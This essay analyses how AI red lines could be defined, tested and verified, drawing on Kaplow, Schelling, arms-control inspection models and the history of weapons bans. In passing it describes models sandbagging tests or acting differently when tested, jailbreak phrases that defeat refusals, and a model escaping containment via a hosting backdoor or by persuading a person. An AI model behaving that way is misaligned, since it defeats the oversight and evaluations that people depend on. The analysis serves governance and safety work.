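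Rules are a better investment than standards when the same question comes up often. Suppose a rule costs $10 million to write and $10,000 to apply each time, while a standard costs $1 million to write and $100,000 to apply. The total costs are equal at 100 cases, and beyond that the rule is cheaper. An AI company may have to decide whether to refuse a request millions of times a day, so it needs something close to a rule. It decides whether a new model has a dangerous capability only a few times a year, so on cost alone, a panel of experts applying a standard might be enough.

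Another of Kaplow's arguments matters more for catastrophic harms. He argues that people are more likely to follow a rule when they can easily find out what it requires than a standard whose content is decided only after they act. A court can develop the meaning of "reasonable speed" over thousands of minor accidents, but the meaning of "facilitating" a biological weapon should be settled before anyone succeeds in doing it.

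The usual objection to rules is that they are over-inclusive, forbidding some harmless acts, and under-inclusive, permitting some harmful ones. A speed limit, for example, stops a careful driver from going faster on an empty road but allows someone to drive just below the limit in thick fog. Experts at The Future Society's meeting discussed an AI proposal with both faults. It would bar AI systems from generating biochemical formulas, molecular structures or protein sequences that could be used to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Read literally, this would stop a system from giving the formula for chlorine, which is a school chemistry example as well as a First World War weapon. It would also let the system explain why a batch of bacteria had failed to grow, as long as the explanation contained no formula, structure or sequence.

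Better drafting can reduce both faults. Kaplow separates how detailed a law is from whether lawmakers settle its content before or after people act. He repeats the distinction in *General Characteristics of Rules*, a 2012 encyclopedia entry. Bad fit comes mainly from a lack of detail. A speed limit that is lower in fog is still a rule, and it fits better than a single number. A ban on weapons advice could also be more detailed, distinguishing common chemicals from rare ones and general explanations from help with a particular batch.

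The two-boundary method combines rules and standards. It works like a rule for clear cases from the start and like a standard for the grey area, and each decision about a grey case turns a little more of the standard into a rule. Some treaties are similar, such as the Chemical Weapons Convention, which combines a broad ban with lists of chemicals that states can update.

### Why "no gas" held

More detail can make a ban fit better, but it may make the ban harder for rivals to agree on. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) asks how enemies at war can settle on limits when they can barely communicate. Each side has to guess which limit the other will expect, so they tend to settle on one that stands out, called a focal point. For example, two people who must divide $100 without talking can coordinate on an even split, whether or not it is fair, because each knows the other will think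 of it.

Schelling's main example is poison gas, which the armies of the Second World War did not use. "No gas" needed no explanation, whereas "some gas" would have raised questions about how much, where and under what circumstances. A partial limit, such as allowing gas only against soldiers or only in defence, might have been fairer in its effect on the war, but neither side could have been confident that the other had the same limit in mind. A failed first attempt might also have ruined the chance of any limit at all.

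He concludes that tacit agreements need terms that differ in kind from the alternatives, not just in degree. He makes the same argument about American help to French forces in Indochina, which included material but not people. Had the Americans added air power, others could have recognised that as the new limit. A limited *amount* of air power would have been much harder to communicate, because nothing marks where a moderate amount ends.

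Schelling applies the argument to nuclear weapons in *Arms and Influence*, which Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026) reproduces at length. If ten are acceptable, he asks, why not eleven, twenty or a hundred? Once a country has used one against an especially important target, it will find a second target almost as compelling. He compares a one-kiloton nuclear bomb with a single attack using a thousand tons of ordinary explosives, which have about the same explosive power. The line between nuclear and conventional weapons holds anyway, because everybody recognises the difference and expects everybody else to.

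Some candidate AI red lines mark a difference in kind, such as "AI never launches a nuclear weapon" and "AI may recommend an action on the power grid but a human must carry it out". Limits on training compute or on how fast AI may improve itself are matters of degree. Participants in The Future Society's discussion said that AI systems were already helping to improve AI systems, so any limit someone chose would be contentious. There is no obvious point between a little help and a lot at which to set the limit.

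Schelling's argument for simple limits is strongest when communication is poor, but governments negotiating an AI treaty can talk for as long as they like. He says that with enough time and legal resources, negotiators could have drawn a line across Korea almost anywhere. He also says that countries in the Second World War followed the detailed Geneva conventions on matters such as the treatment of prisoners to a remarkable extent, even though some of them had little moral restraint. They had worked out the details in advance, and each had reason to comply so that the others would. Rivals can therefore keep to a detailed agreement if they write it before the crisis. If an AI emergency came before a treaty, they would probably have to rely on a rule as simple as "no gas".

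An agreement can also state its prohibition simply and put the detail in its definitions. Politicians and the public need a prohibition they can recognise, while inspectors need precise terms and criteria for compliance. The land mine ban, for example, put its exceptions in the definitions. But definitions can become so permissive that the agreement no longer prohibits what it appears to. If an agreement requires a human to approve every strike, but counts it as approval when someone clears hundreds an hour without reading them, it has lost most of its purpose.

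### The case against an exact line

Opponents of precise red lines think they help the wrong people, because everyone can see how close they may go. If a model is considered too dangerous when it lets 30 per cent of novices succeed, a company can sell one that lets 29 per cent succeed and truthfully say it complied. A developer might also train a model to do badly on the particular tasks inspectors use while leaving the underlying ability intact, and a user might split a forbidden request into several permitted ones. If the rule names the exact laboratory steps that models must not explain, would-be attackers can also learn from it which steps are hardest.

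Demanding precise evidence can also delay action. Several participants in The Future Society's discussion argued that the AI industry's push for "quantifiable evidence" could mean that harms from manipulation never get addressed. The effects of manipulation are hard to measure because they differ between people and often appear late.

Some writers on deterrence defend ambiguity for a different reason, arguing that people who don't know exactly what will provoke a response may keep further away. Schelling's work partly supports this. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, he rejects the idea that a trip wire, a force whose presence threatens to draw a larger power into a war, either works or doesn't. There is a range of probabilities between these extremes, and a modest chance of a terrible response may be enough to deter. He also developed the "threat that leaves something to chance". *Explaining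 Limited Conflicts* describes crisis models that use this idea, in which no player ever decides to start a war, but a player may give up some control and so raise the risk of one. The same study notes as a weakness that these accounts did not specify how events would get out of control.

These arguments mostly defend uncertainty about the response, not about what is forbidden. Soldiers stationed on a border mark a clear line even if nobody knows what their government will do after an attack. Schelling thinks a country may sometimes want to be unpredictable or break the rules to shock an opponent, but in the passages that Isegoria reproduces, he adds that breaking a rule communicates more because the rule exists.

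Uncertainty about what is forbidden deters cautious people who can easily stay away. It is less effective against a company that has spent billions of dollars on a model and has a strong incentive to read a vague rule in its own favour. It also undermines the demand that developers prove compliance in advance, because nobody can prove that a system meets a condition that the regulator has not defined.

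Broad standards work better than precise rules for harms that are individually small, vary widely and can be put right afterwards, such as defamation and many kinds of manipulation. A court applying a broad standard can deal with a trick that no legislator foresaw, and people learn from its decisions. Precision is more useful when the first violation could be catastrophic, when a developer must show compliance before release, or when rivals need to agree on whether someone has crossed the line. Weapons advice meets all three conditions, so it needs an exact definition, even though some people will exploit that definition.

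A regulator can still make the test harder to exploit by publishing the definition and the pass mark but keeping the test tasks secret and changing them often. School exams work this way. Students know the syllabus and the grade they need but not the questions, so the most reliable way to pass is to learn the subject.

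## How anyone can check that the line has not been crossed

AI developers usually run their own tests and report their own results, which makes the results less credible, like exam results when students mark their own papers. So even when a red line is precise, outsiders may not know whether a developer has crossed it.

Suppose the line forbids AI systems that copy themselves without permission. An inspector could ask whether a system can copy itself, whether it tends to try when it gets the chance, or whether it has done so. These questions about capability, tendency and action need different evidence, and the inspector's access to it depends on who they work for.

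| | Developer | Regulator | Rival state |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Capability:** could it? | Can test the full model, strip out its refusals and give it tools. A success proves the capability. A failure proves only that these efforts didn't produce it. | Can run the same tests if the law grants access. Otherwise has only the developer's report. | Can test public versions, which proves little about unreleased models. Can estimate the computing power used in training, which is only a proxy. |
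| **Tendency:** would it? | Can run many trials and monitor internal use. Clean trials put a ceiling on the rate of violations in the conditions tested. | Can repeat some of the trials and ask why they represent real use. | Can watch public products. Learns almost nothing about military or internal systems. |
| **Act:** did it? | Has logs, which show what happened on the machines that keep them. | Can compare the developer's logs with a cloud provider's and hear from whistleblowers. | Has spies, satellites and visible damage, which may prove that something happened without proving who did it. |

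### Why a failed test proves less than a passed one

An inspector could give a model 50 attempts to copy itself to a second server inside a sealed network. One success would show that the model can do this, at least some of the time and with the tools it was given.

If all 50 attempts fail, the model may still have the capability. The prompt may have been clumsy, the model may have lacked a tool or run out of time, or its training may have made it refuse. Models may also behave differently when someone is testing them. In any of these cases, a more skilful or persistent user might succeed.

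A test can show that a model has crossed a capability line but can't show for certain that it hasn't, which is a problem because developers demonstrate compliance by having their models fail the test. Testers can make a failure more convincing by putting in more effort, up to a limit eval if they have the resources. They should also date the result. A released model's weights may stay the same for years while the tools people attach to it improve, so a failure in January may not be good evidence of what the model can do in December.

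A developer that wants to sell a model has a reason to stop testing after the first failure, so it is better for someone else to run the tests. The results can still be hard to interpret, as those of some biology tests were in 2025 and 2026.

### Three billion clean trials

Clean trials are more informative about tendencies, because the question is how often a model breaks the rule. Suppose a model violates a red line with probability *p* each time it has the opportunity, and the trials are independent. The chance of *n* trials without a violation is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the 95 per cent upper bound on the violation rate, we find the value of *p* at which that chance is only 5 per cent:

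(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

If *n* independent trials produce no violations, the 95 per cent upper bound on the violation rate *p* is the solution to (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the bound is about 3/*n*. After 300 clean trials, a tester can say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 1 per cent. To claim a rate below one in a million, the tester needs about three million clean trials. If there is one violation, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, and the tester needs about 4.7 million trials to make the same claim.

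A large company could ask a model three million short questions, but three million hour-long AI agent tasks would take 342 years if run one after another, or about four months with 1,000 copies running at once. The trials must also give the model an opportunity to break the rule. For example, three million conversations about cooking would not show whether the model would help someone make nerve gas.

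Aviation regulators ask for a much lower rate, no more than about one catastrophic failure of an aircraft system per billion flight hours. Demonstrating this by testing alone would take about three billion hours without such a failure, so manufacturers instead measure how often individual parts fail and design the aircraft so that several would have to fail together to cause a catastrophe. If two independent parts each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours.

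AI developers can't yet do this calculation for a language model, because nobody knows how to divide one into parts with separate, measurable failure rates. They can add a filter on top of the model's refusals, but a disguised request that fools one may well fool the other, so multiplying the two failure rates would be wrong.

Adversarial users also break the assumption that trials are independent, because they study each refusal and adjust the next attempt. Suppose a certain phrase gets past the model's refusals but appears in fewer than one in a billion ordinary requests. Three million random trials would almost certainly not include it, yet an attacker who found it could cause a violation nearly every time.

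The OECD-hosted post adds that AI systems may find such phrases themselves while exploring their own capabilities. It concludes that a system has to behave safely for essentially all human inputs. Testing by skilled attackers helps, but if 20 experts spend three months attacking a model and find nothing, there is no formula for turning that result into a violation rate.

### Making the developer prove it

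Advocates of red lines reply that developers should be the ones to deal with the difficulty of proving safety. The OECD-hosted post calls for developers to produce a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use.

The post gives two reasons why developers of current language models would probably fail. The models' internal workings are opaque, so it is hard to make any quantitative claim about what they will do. Developers also train them largely to imitate people, who do many unsafe things, so a better analysis might only confirm that a model will cross the line. The first reason is hard to dispute, but the second is a prediction that would have to be tested separately for each red line.

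A safety case can rely on restrictions around the model instead of its good behaviour. A developer could argue that a system can't copy itself because it can't read its own weights, its network blocks large transfers and a monitor shuts it down if it tries. Engineers can test each of these claims. But the argument covers only that installation and fails if somebody steals the weights. Participants in The Future Society's discussion also warned that a capable model might get around restrictions on its access by finding a backdoor in its hosting environment or persuading a person to act for it.

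The burden of proof determines what happens when evidence is missing, though shifting it doesn't produce any new evidence. If a regulator must prove danger, a company can release a system that nobody understands. Requiring the company to prove safety makes it wait until it can. When the harm would be irreversible, waiting seems much more acceptable, even if it keeps some harmless systems off the market.

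The regulator must still be able to recognise a bad argument, but the company will usually know far more about the system. Participants in the same discussion worried that AI capabilities might eventually advance too quickly for anyone to prepare the kind of safety case that aviation regulators expect.

They also suggested ways to give regulators more evidence. Cloud providers could log large AI workloads, and regulators could require monitoring of a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Developers could make tamper-proof commitments about a system's capabilities and limits before releasing it. Such a record would prove that a company hadn't quietly changed its claims, but not that the claims were true. Another suggestion was to measure companies against their own safety frameworks, which is practical but lets each company choose its own standard.

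Regulators currently rely heavily on what companies tell them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that neither the European Union, the United States nor the United Kingdom had set up an independent technical way to check whether a company had reported its training compute accurately or disclosed all its relevant training runs.

### When inspection reveals too much

A government can order a company to admit inspectors, but it can't order a rival government to do so. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, ask why states don't agree to inspect each other. Arms races are expensive, so two rivals should both be better off if they agree to stop and check each other for cheating. But inspectors also learn other things, and someone who checks a military base for banned missiles may find out how to attack it.

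In their model, one state could arm in secret and the other tries to detect it. Leaving out the discounting of future payoffs, the first state will keep the agreement if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × *S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*.

Here λ is the chance that a secret attempt to arm succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the other state detects an attempt that hasn't yet succeeded. *S* is the reward for complying, which the state loses if it gets caught or if its new weapons appear. *G* is what it gains from having the weapons, and *k* is the cost of trying.

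Suppose λ is 0.1, *S* is 10 and *k* is 1. To deter cheating, inspectors need to catch at least a third of unsuccessful attempts if *G* is 50, and 89 per cent if *G* is 100.

This sets a minimum level of transparency. There is also a maximum, above which inspectors would learn so much that their government would rather exploit the information than keep the agreement. An agreement that depends on inspections is possible only if the minimum is below the maximum. Coe and Vaynman show that if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, the two sides could always reach an agreement, however strong the temptation to cheat.

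They find the same conflict in arms races that account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections because it thought the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might expose its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them because it feared German rearmament. The most successful agreement of the period limited large warships, which spies could count without inspections.

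For AI, the minimum could be very high and the maximum very low. If a government thinks the most capable AI would give it a decisive military advantage, *G* is enormous. An inspector can count warships without acquiring one, but thorough tests of a dangerous capability require extensive access to the model, and an inspector who copied the weights would have the capability too. The data centre might also hold commercial secrets and run military software.

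How easily a red line can be checked depends on what it forbids. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing fissile material with a ban on turning it into weapons. Production is slow and takes place in a few large plants, but weaponisation could happen quickly at any of many military bases, so inspectors would need to see much more to check a ban on it. Likewise, inspectors would need to see more to check a ban on secretly using a finished model than a ban on large training runs.

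### Technologies that look alike

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) identifies two features that make a technology hard to control. The first is how hard it is to tell military uses from civilian ones, which determines how closely inspectors have to look. The second is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology, which determines how much inspectors would see beyond what they need to check.

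Rockets show why the first feature matters. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union tried to freeze their missile forces, but Soviet space rockets and missiles used the same boosters and launch sites, so the Americans demanded inspections. The Soviets refused. By the early 1970s missiles sat in underground silos and space rockets looked different, so each side could check the other's missiles from a distance. The United States stopped asking for inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits.

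When a technology has both features, Vaynman and Volpe place it in a "dead zone" for arms control, where inspectors need to look closely but letting them do so is too risky for either side. They scored 24 weapons technologies and found that almost all of those in this zone, including cyber weapons and drones, had no agreement. They used the same criteria for each technology, but they already knew how the negotiations had ended, which may have made the pattern look a little neater than it was.

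The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined it and then ran a huge secret weapons programme, partly under civilian cover. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 requires members to declare their stockpiles and relevant factories and lets international inspectors visit. In 2023 the inspectors confirmed the destruction of the last declared stockpile, but they had less success finding weapons that states hid. Syria joined in 2013, and investigators later concluded that its air force had used chemical weapons in 2017.

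Vaynman and Volpe help explain why the Chemical Weapons Convention has inspectors and the Biological Weapons Convention doesn't. Chemicals and biological agents both have many civilian uses, but armed forces confined chemical weapons to specialised units, so inspectors would learn little about the rest of the military. The main worry was that inspectors would learn trade secrets, and the chemical industry pressed for limits on inspections to protect them. Biotechnology, by contrast, became much more widely used after the 1950s, and some lethal biological agents are microscopic and have peaceful uses.

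AI resembles biotechnology more than chemical weapons. Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to look much like civilian AI, with any differences hidden in its source code. They also expect AI to become so widespread that even limited access could expose other secrets. They therefore predict that attempts to control military AI will fail, and suggest that governments focus on managing what states visibly do instead of limiting capabilities.

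This advice favours red lines on how AI is used, such as a ban on AI attacks against power grids, because other countries can see the effects. But as Vaynman and Volpe admit, states can then respond only after the damage is done. That may be tolerable for a power cut, but for a pandemic weapon or an AI system that has escaped human control, responding afterwards defeats the purpose of having a red line.

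Their prediction may also be too pessimistic for a treaty that banned all training runs above a certain size. Inspectors wouldn't need to distinguish military from civilian AI, because the ban would cover both. They would still have to find the training runs and measure them without learning too much.

### What inspectors could use now

Much of the recent research on AI agreements looks for ways to verify compliance. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into four checks. Inspectors have to confirm that declared models and outputs really came from the declared work, and that the models, data and code have the properties the rules require. They also have to check that known data centres aren't doing anything undeclared, and that nobody has a hidden data centre.

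The study describes six sources of evidence: security features inside AI chips, devices that tap the traffic between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and espionage. Whistleblowers, interviews and espionage need little new technology, but nobody knows how well they would work against a state that keeps its staff loyal. Baker and colleagues think states could probably get around the chip features, network taps and sensors until researchers make substantial progress.

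Ansari reviewed 20 hardware mechanisms and came to a similar conclusion. Inspectors could visit data centres today, and software can already recognise AI training from signs such as power use and network traffic. The software was 95 per cent accurate when operators cooperated, but nobody has systematically tested it against an operator trying to disguise the work. Ansari also found no published false-alarm rate for detecting training from power use. That rate matters because a few false accusations could destroy a real treaty, a risk that Coe and Vaynman's model leaves out by assuming that monitoring never produces one.

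The mechanisms that would reveal the least information are further from being ready. Chips that reliably count their own operations would take between 18 months and four years to develop, and another four years to become sufficiently widespread. Chips with secure areas can already be used to verify some of the software they run, but according to Ansari the current versions don't work across many chips at once, and a frontier training run uses hundreds or thousands. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that would record a cluster's network traffic so that both sides could check it later. The design is schematic and doesn't specify how to decide whether the declared work is allowed.

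Physical access to data centres is the readiest method of verification, but also among the most intrusive. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, are hopeful because such access can often substitute for technology that doesn't exist yet. This is technically sound, but Coe and Vaynman's cases suggest that a rival will refuse the access. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) lists some less invasive options, including video inspections and unannounced requests to send particular chips back. These would help confirm who has the chips, but not what the chips have been computing.

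Inspectors also have to know which buildings to visit. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that satellites can reliably spot data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, because their cooling equipment is unusual for buildings of that size. A facility with 100 chips fits in a 12-metre container and has no distinctive appearance.

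The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single analysis, in which a classifier found every data centre above that size in its sample and missed all the smaller ones. It also assumes that nobody is trying to hide data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden facilities with 10,000 or even 100,000 chips. They think around a million of the world's roughly 20 million advanced AI chips might remain unaccounted for even after further tracing.

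Whether a hidden facility matters depends on the treaty's limit. Four proposals would ban training runs above limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. If each chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, a hidden site with 10,000 chips would need almost eight years to reach 10²⁷. A site with 1,000 chips would reach 10²⁴ in about a month. The higher limit would therefore be much easier to enforce, unless a cheater could link many small sites together. But as algorithms improve, developers need less computing power to reach the same capability, so negotiators would have to keep lowering the limit towards the range where inspectors can't detect violations.

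Limits on how people use a finished model are even harder to check, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training one. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) concludes that software for classifying what chips are doing could give high confidence only if it covered nearly all the relevant clusters. Even then, users might disguise forbidden work as something permitted.

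States could make up for some of these gaps by deciding in advance what to infer when a state refuses to cooperate with inspectors. Baker and colleagues suggest that a treaty could treat refusal as a presumed violation, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation. This puts the burden of proof on the suspected state, much as a safety case puts it on the developer. But Iraq refused to cooperate fully even though it had no weapons of mass destruction left to hide, and the United States wrongly concluded that it had them and invaded.

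## How a line becomes one that rivals accept

The inspectors in Iraq enforced a rule that the UN Security Council had imposed on a defeated country. Nobody can impose a red line on the United States or China, so both would have to accept it. That is part of what advocates mean when they ask for universal lines.

"Universal" can refer to states, developers, contexts or time. A line that is universal across states binds the United States, China and every other country. One that is universal across developers applies the same rule to a start-up that gives away its models as to the largest company. A line that applies in all contexts covers military and secret work as well as commercial products, and one that is universal over time still applies when a rival pulls ahead or a new government takes office. A line can have one of these properties without the others. The European Union's ban on social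 scoring, for example, applies to any company that sells such a system in Europe, but other governments can still use one, and the law exempts AI built solely for military or national security purposes.

How universal a red line needs to be depends on its purpose, and a line meant to deter needs to be the least universal. Israel's 1976 line in southern Lebanon applied only to Syria, which understood it without any other country's agreement. Such a threat does have to last, because Syria could have ignored a line that Israel might soon stop defending.

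One large market may be enough to force developers to build safeguards. A company that must prove a model safe before selling it in Europe may put the same safeguards into every version, because maintaining two versions is expensive. But experts at a Future Society meeting warned that providers might instead withdraw from regions with strict red lines. People there would lose the service, and other governments might loosen their rules to avoid the same result.

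A red line meant to give warning has to cover every developer that might reach a dangerous capability first. If military laboratories are exempt, one of them could develop such a capability a year before any company reports one. But a line for this purpose only requires governments to accept a duty to report, which may be easier to agree on than a prohibition.

Coordinating rivals is the hardest thing for a red line to do. The line has to bind everyone in the race, because otherwise a developer can argue, as Anthropic has, that stopping alone would only let less careful competitors take the lead. It also has to cover military work, where governments most fear falling behind. It needn't bind the many countries that have no prospect of training a frontier model, at least until training becomes much cheaper. Those countries could still help by refusing to host companies that move abroad to escape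 the line.

### What weapons bans needed from the great powers

The political scientist Richard Price argues in *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997) that states came to treat gas differently from other weapons in large part because of the Hague declaration of 1899. He argues that the cruelty of gas doesn't explain the difference, and neither does its limited usefulness. Armies kept flamethrowers, which also kill horribly. Delegates could accept the declaration fairly easily because nobody had yet used gas shells in war. Both sides went on to use gas in the First World War, but the declaration had already marked it as a weapon that needed a special justification.

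The rule against gas survived for decades without full legal support from the great powers, and their conduct did more to sustain it than the treaties they signed. The United States refused to sign the 1899 declaration and didn't ratify its successor, the Geneva Protocol of 1925, until 1975. President Roosevelt nonetheless promised in 1943 that American forces would not use gas unless an enemy did so first, and the armies fighting in Europe did not use gas on the battlefield.

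The rule protected some people better than others. Italy used mustard gas in Ethiopia in the 1930s and Japan used gas in China, both against opponents who could not retaliate with gas. This supports Scharre and Lamberth's view that restraint depended partly on fear of retaliation. Fear can't be the whole explanation, because Britain and Germany also feared each other's bombers and still bombed each other's cities.

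Nina Tannenwald's *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007) describes a norm that developed against the wishes of the strongest power. In 1955 President Eisenhower said he saw no reason not to use nuclear weapons as one would use a bullet. But protest movements, allies and non-nuclear governments kept insisting that these weapons were different, and American leaders found that using them would do increasing political damage. Tannenwald argues that deterrence alone can't explain their restraint, since the United States also held back in Korea, Vietnam and Iraq, against opponents with no nuclear weapons.

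The public may feel the taboo less strongly than this account suggests. In survey experiments that Press, Sagan and Valentino published in 2013, many Americans approved of a nuclear strike when it was described as more effective than a conventional one. The great powers still observe the taboo but refuse to put it into law, and no nuclear-armed state has joined the 2017 treaty that bans nuclear weapons.

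A ban on using nuclear weapons can grow stronger without a treaty because everyone can see that another year has passed without a nuclear attack. A ban on an AI capability wouldn't build up a similar record, because outsiders can't see that a laboratory has refrained from training a dangerous model, and so its restraint sets no example for others.

The 1995 ban on blinding lasers is the best precedent for getting every great power to accept a prohibition early. States adopted it by consensus as a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, before any army had deployed such lasers in large numbers. American companies had been developing them, and a Chinese company had offered one for sale. All five permanent members of the Security Council have since joined, though the United States did not do so until 2009. To get that support, negotiators accepted a narrow text that permits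 blinding as a side effect of other military lasers.

Campaigners against land mines started in the same forum, where in 1996 they got only complicated restrictions. Canada then invited governments that wanted a complete ban to negotiate one separately, and they signed the Mine Ban Treaty 14 months later, in December 1997. The United States did not join because the other negotiators refused its request for an exception for the Korean peninsula. China, Russia, India and Pakistan did not join either.

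The treaty changed behaviour even among some countries that didn't join. Most countries that had made antipersonnel mines stopped, and the United States hardly used them after 1991. But Russia laid huge numbers of mines after invading Ukraine, and in 2024 the United States agreed to send mines to Ukraine. In 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, all of which border Russia, gave notice that they would leave the treaty. A ban can therefore last for decades without a great power joining it, and still lose members that the power threatens.

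An absent great power also matters more when a single violation could harm everyone. Each country that gives up land mines spares some farmers and children, no matter who refuses to join, but one violation could be enough to cause an engineered pandemic or let an AI system escape human control. Suppose *n* states can commit such a violation, and each independently complies with probability *q*. The chance that all comply is *q*ⁿ. If *q* is 95 per cent, this is about 90 per cent for two states but only 60 per cent for ten.

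Real states don't decide independently, so the formula is only a rough guide. It still helps to separate AI red lines that could follow the example of the Mine Ban Treaty from those that couldn't. A treaty against AI surveillance would protect the citizens of its members even if China and the United States stayed out, but without them a treaty against self-replicating AI would achieve little, because it wouldn't cover most of the developers likely to build it.

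Governments negotiating over autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human control, may soon have to choose between these approaches. They meet under the convention that produced the laser ban, and it works by consensus, so a few countries can delay an agreement. A week-long conference in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 with an agreement to "elaborate" on a possible accord by 2028 but no commitment to binding rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Brazil, Austria and five other countries had proposed starting negotiations on a rule book. Activists said most countries supported work on a treaty, and they accused Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language. The supporters could write their own treaty, as Canada and its partners did, but the countries whose armies lead in the technology would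 probably not join.

### Support for lines that nobody has named

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* won broad support without naming a single red line. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, one of the lead organisers, explains that they wanted to build the broadest and most influential coalition possible and work out the best red lines afterwards. They also left out the word "extinction" because they believed most heads of state and organisations would not have signed a text that contained it. Instead, they wrote about losing meaningful human control, which policymakers found more concrete.

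Segerie expects scientists and diplomats to define the lines, and suggests that a technical body could then update the details as the science develops. Some of the limits have no obvious cutoff, but that doesn't trouble him. Aviation and nuclear regulators also have to pick a maximum acceptable chance of catastrophe. They could have set it ten times higher or lower, but he thinks it matters more that they chose a number.

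Critics reply that people who support unspecified lines have not agreed to anything in particular. One argued that even the examples in the campaign's FAQ are generic targets for regulation, with no clear point at which somebody must act. The critic made up three more in the same style: prohibiting AI that threatens many people's jobs, spreads inaccurate information, or takes water from communities that are short of it. All three would be bad policies, and the organisers would presumably oppose them, but nothing in the call rules them out. The critic also predicted conflict when signatories discover that they thought they were endorsing very different things.

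Suppose each signatory supports seven of the campaign's ten examples, but not always the same seven. They can all sincerely sign a call for red lines, yet the average example has only 70 per cent support, and nobody supports a treaty containing all ten. The campaign says on its website that the answers containing the examples may not reflect every signatory's views.

The critics are right that the signatures don't show support for any specific prohibition. But the signatories did endorse an enforced international agreement with a deadline, which goes further than asking companies to test their models and publish the results.

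Segerie's order of work also has a successful precedent. In 1985 governments agreed in Vienna to protect the ozone layer without limiting the chemicals that damage it. They added limits and dates two years later in the Montreal Protocol. But a broad agreement can stay vague. The Global Call's organisers point out that all 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, adopted a prohibition on using AI for mass surveillance. The prohibition is part of a recommendation with no penalties, and China has continued to run extensive AI surveillance despite adopting it.

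### What happened when experts tried to name them

The Future Society began the more specific work at a closed session of the Athens Roundtable in London on 4 December 2025. It brought together 76 experts from 16 countries, including staff of AI companies, government safety institutes, the OECD and UNESCO. The organisers asked the experts which AI risks nobody should ever permit and how red lines could prevent those risks.

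The answers fell into seven domains:

- large-scale manipulation, psychological exploitation and children's safety
- loss of control over AI
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats
- offensive hacking
- autonomous control of critical infrastructure
- lethal autonomous weapons and military escalation
- human rights and justice

Critical infrastructure and human rights were not among the six areas raised at every earlier workshop in the campaign. The list grew longer and more varied once participants had to name specific prohibitions. Their proposals included banning AI from deciding criminal sentences, banning models that keep updating their own weights while in use, and banning the release of models that can hide secret messages in their output. The Future Society stresses that the proposals had notable support in the discussions but not full consensus.

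Participants disagreed about both the rules and where to negotiate them. Some wanted strict bans to protect children, and others objected that broad restrictions could violate children's freedom of expression and keep them from learning to live with AI. Several saw the UN talks on autonomous weapons as the main venue for military red lines, while others feared that the many non-democratic states involved would stall the talks or dilute the result. The talks did stall a year later, but activists blamed the United States, a democracy, as well as Russia.

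For weapons of mass destruction, several participants preferred to build on existing treaties. Courts could interpret the conventions on biological and chemical weapons as covering help from AI, which would avoid negotiating a new and possibly weaker treaty. Such a red line would start with nearly every country already committed, since 193 states belong to the Chemical Weapons Convention. But it would also inherit the treaties' weaknesses, including the lack of inspectors for biological weapons.

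Participants expected governments and leading AI companies to seek exemptions for national security. They thought both would claim that superficial human oversight satisfied a red line, arguing that everyone benefits if their side wins the AI race against adversaries such as China. An inspector would struggle to tell real review from rubber-stamping.

A national-security exemption does little harm to a ban on, say, AI deciding prison sentences, but it could ruin a ban on AI that improves itself, because a government could move the forbidden research into a military programme. Participants thought any universal red line on rapidly escalating capabilities or loss of control would first require coordination between the United States and China, which they expected to be difficult to secure.

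They broadly agreed not to wait for an ambitious treaty and preferred to start with existing coalitions and laws, writing red lines into public purchasing, financing and industry-specific rules. Countries could also adapt model laws drafted by a body such as the UN's commission on trade law. Under another proposal, governments would set acceptable levels of risk and license independent organisations to check models against them. Companies that fail could lose their permission to operate. These measures could work well for safety engineering because they reach companies through the markets where those companies sell, but they would not reach a rival's army.

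### Where agreement between states stands

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This is the clearest agreement on AI between the United States and China, and one of the shortest. Each country gave up little, because neither wanted to hand that decision to a machine. The line is also easy for anyone to recognise, because a human deciding differs in kind from a machine deciding.

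The 2024 statement is not a treaty and provides no way to check compliance. It covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Global Call's example of a nuclear red line would also prohibit delegating other "critical command-and-control decisions" to AI, although the organisers describe it as a principle on which the two countries have already agreed. The statement would permit an AI system to assess whether an attack was under way, even if the president then had a few minutes to act on that assessment.

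In September 2026 the two governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the official texts, which are almost identical except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name. Beijing said only that it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*

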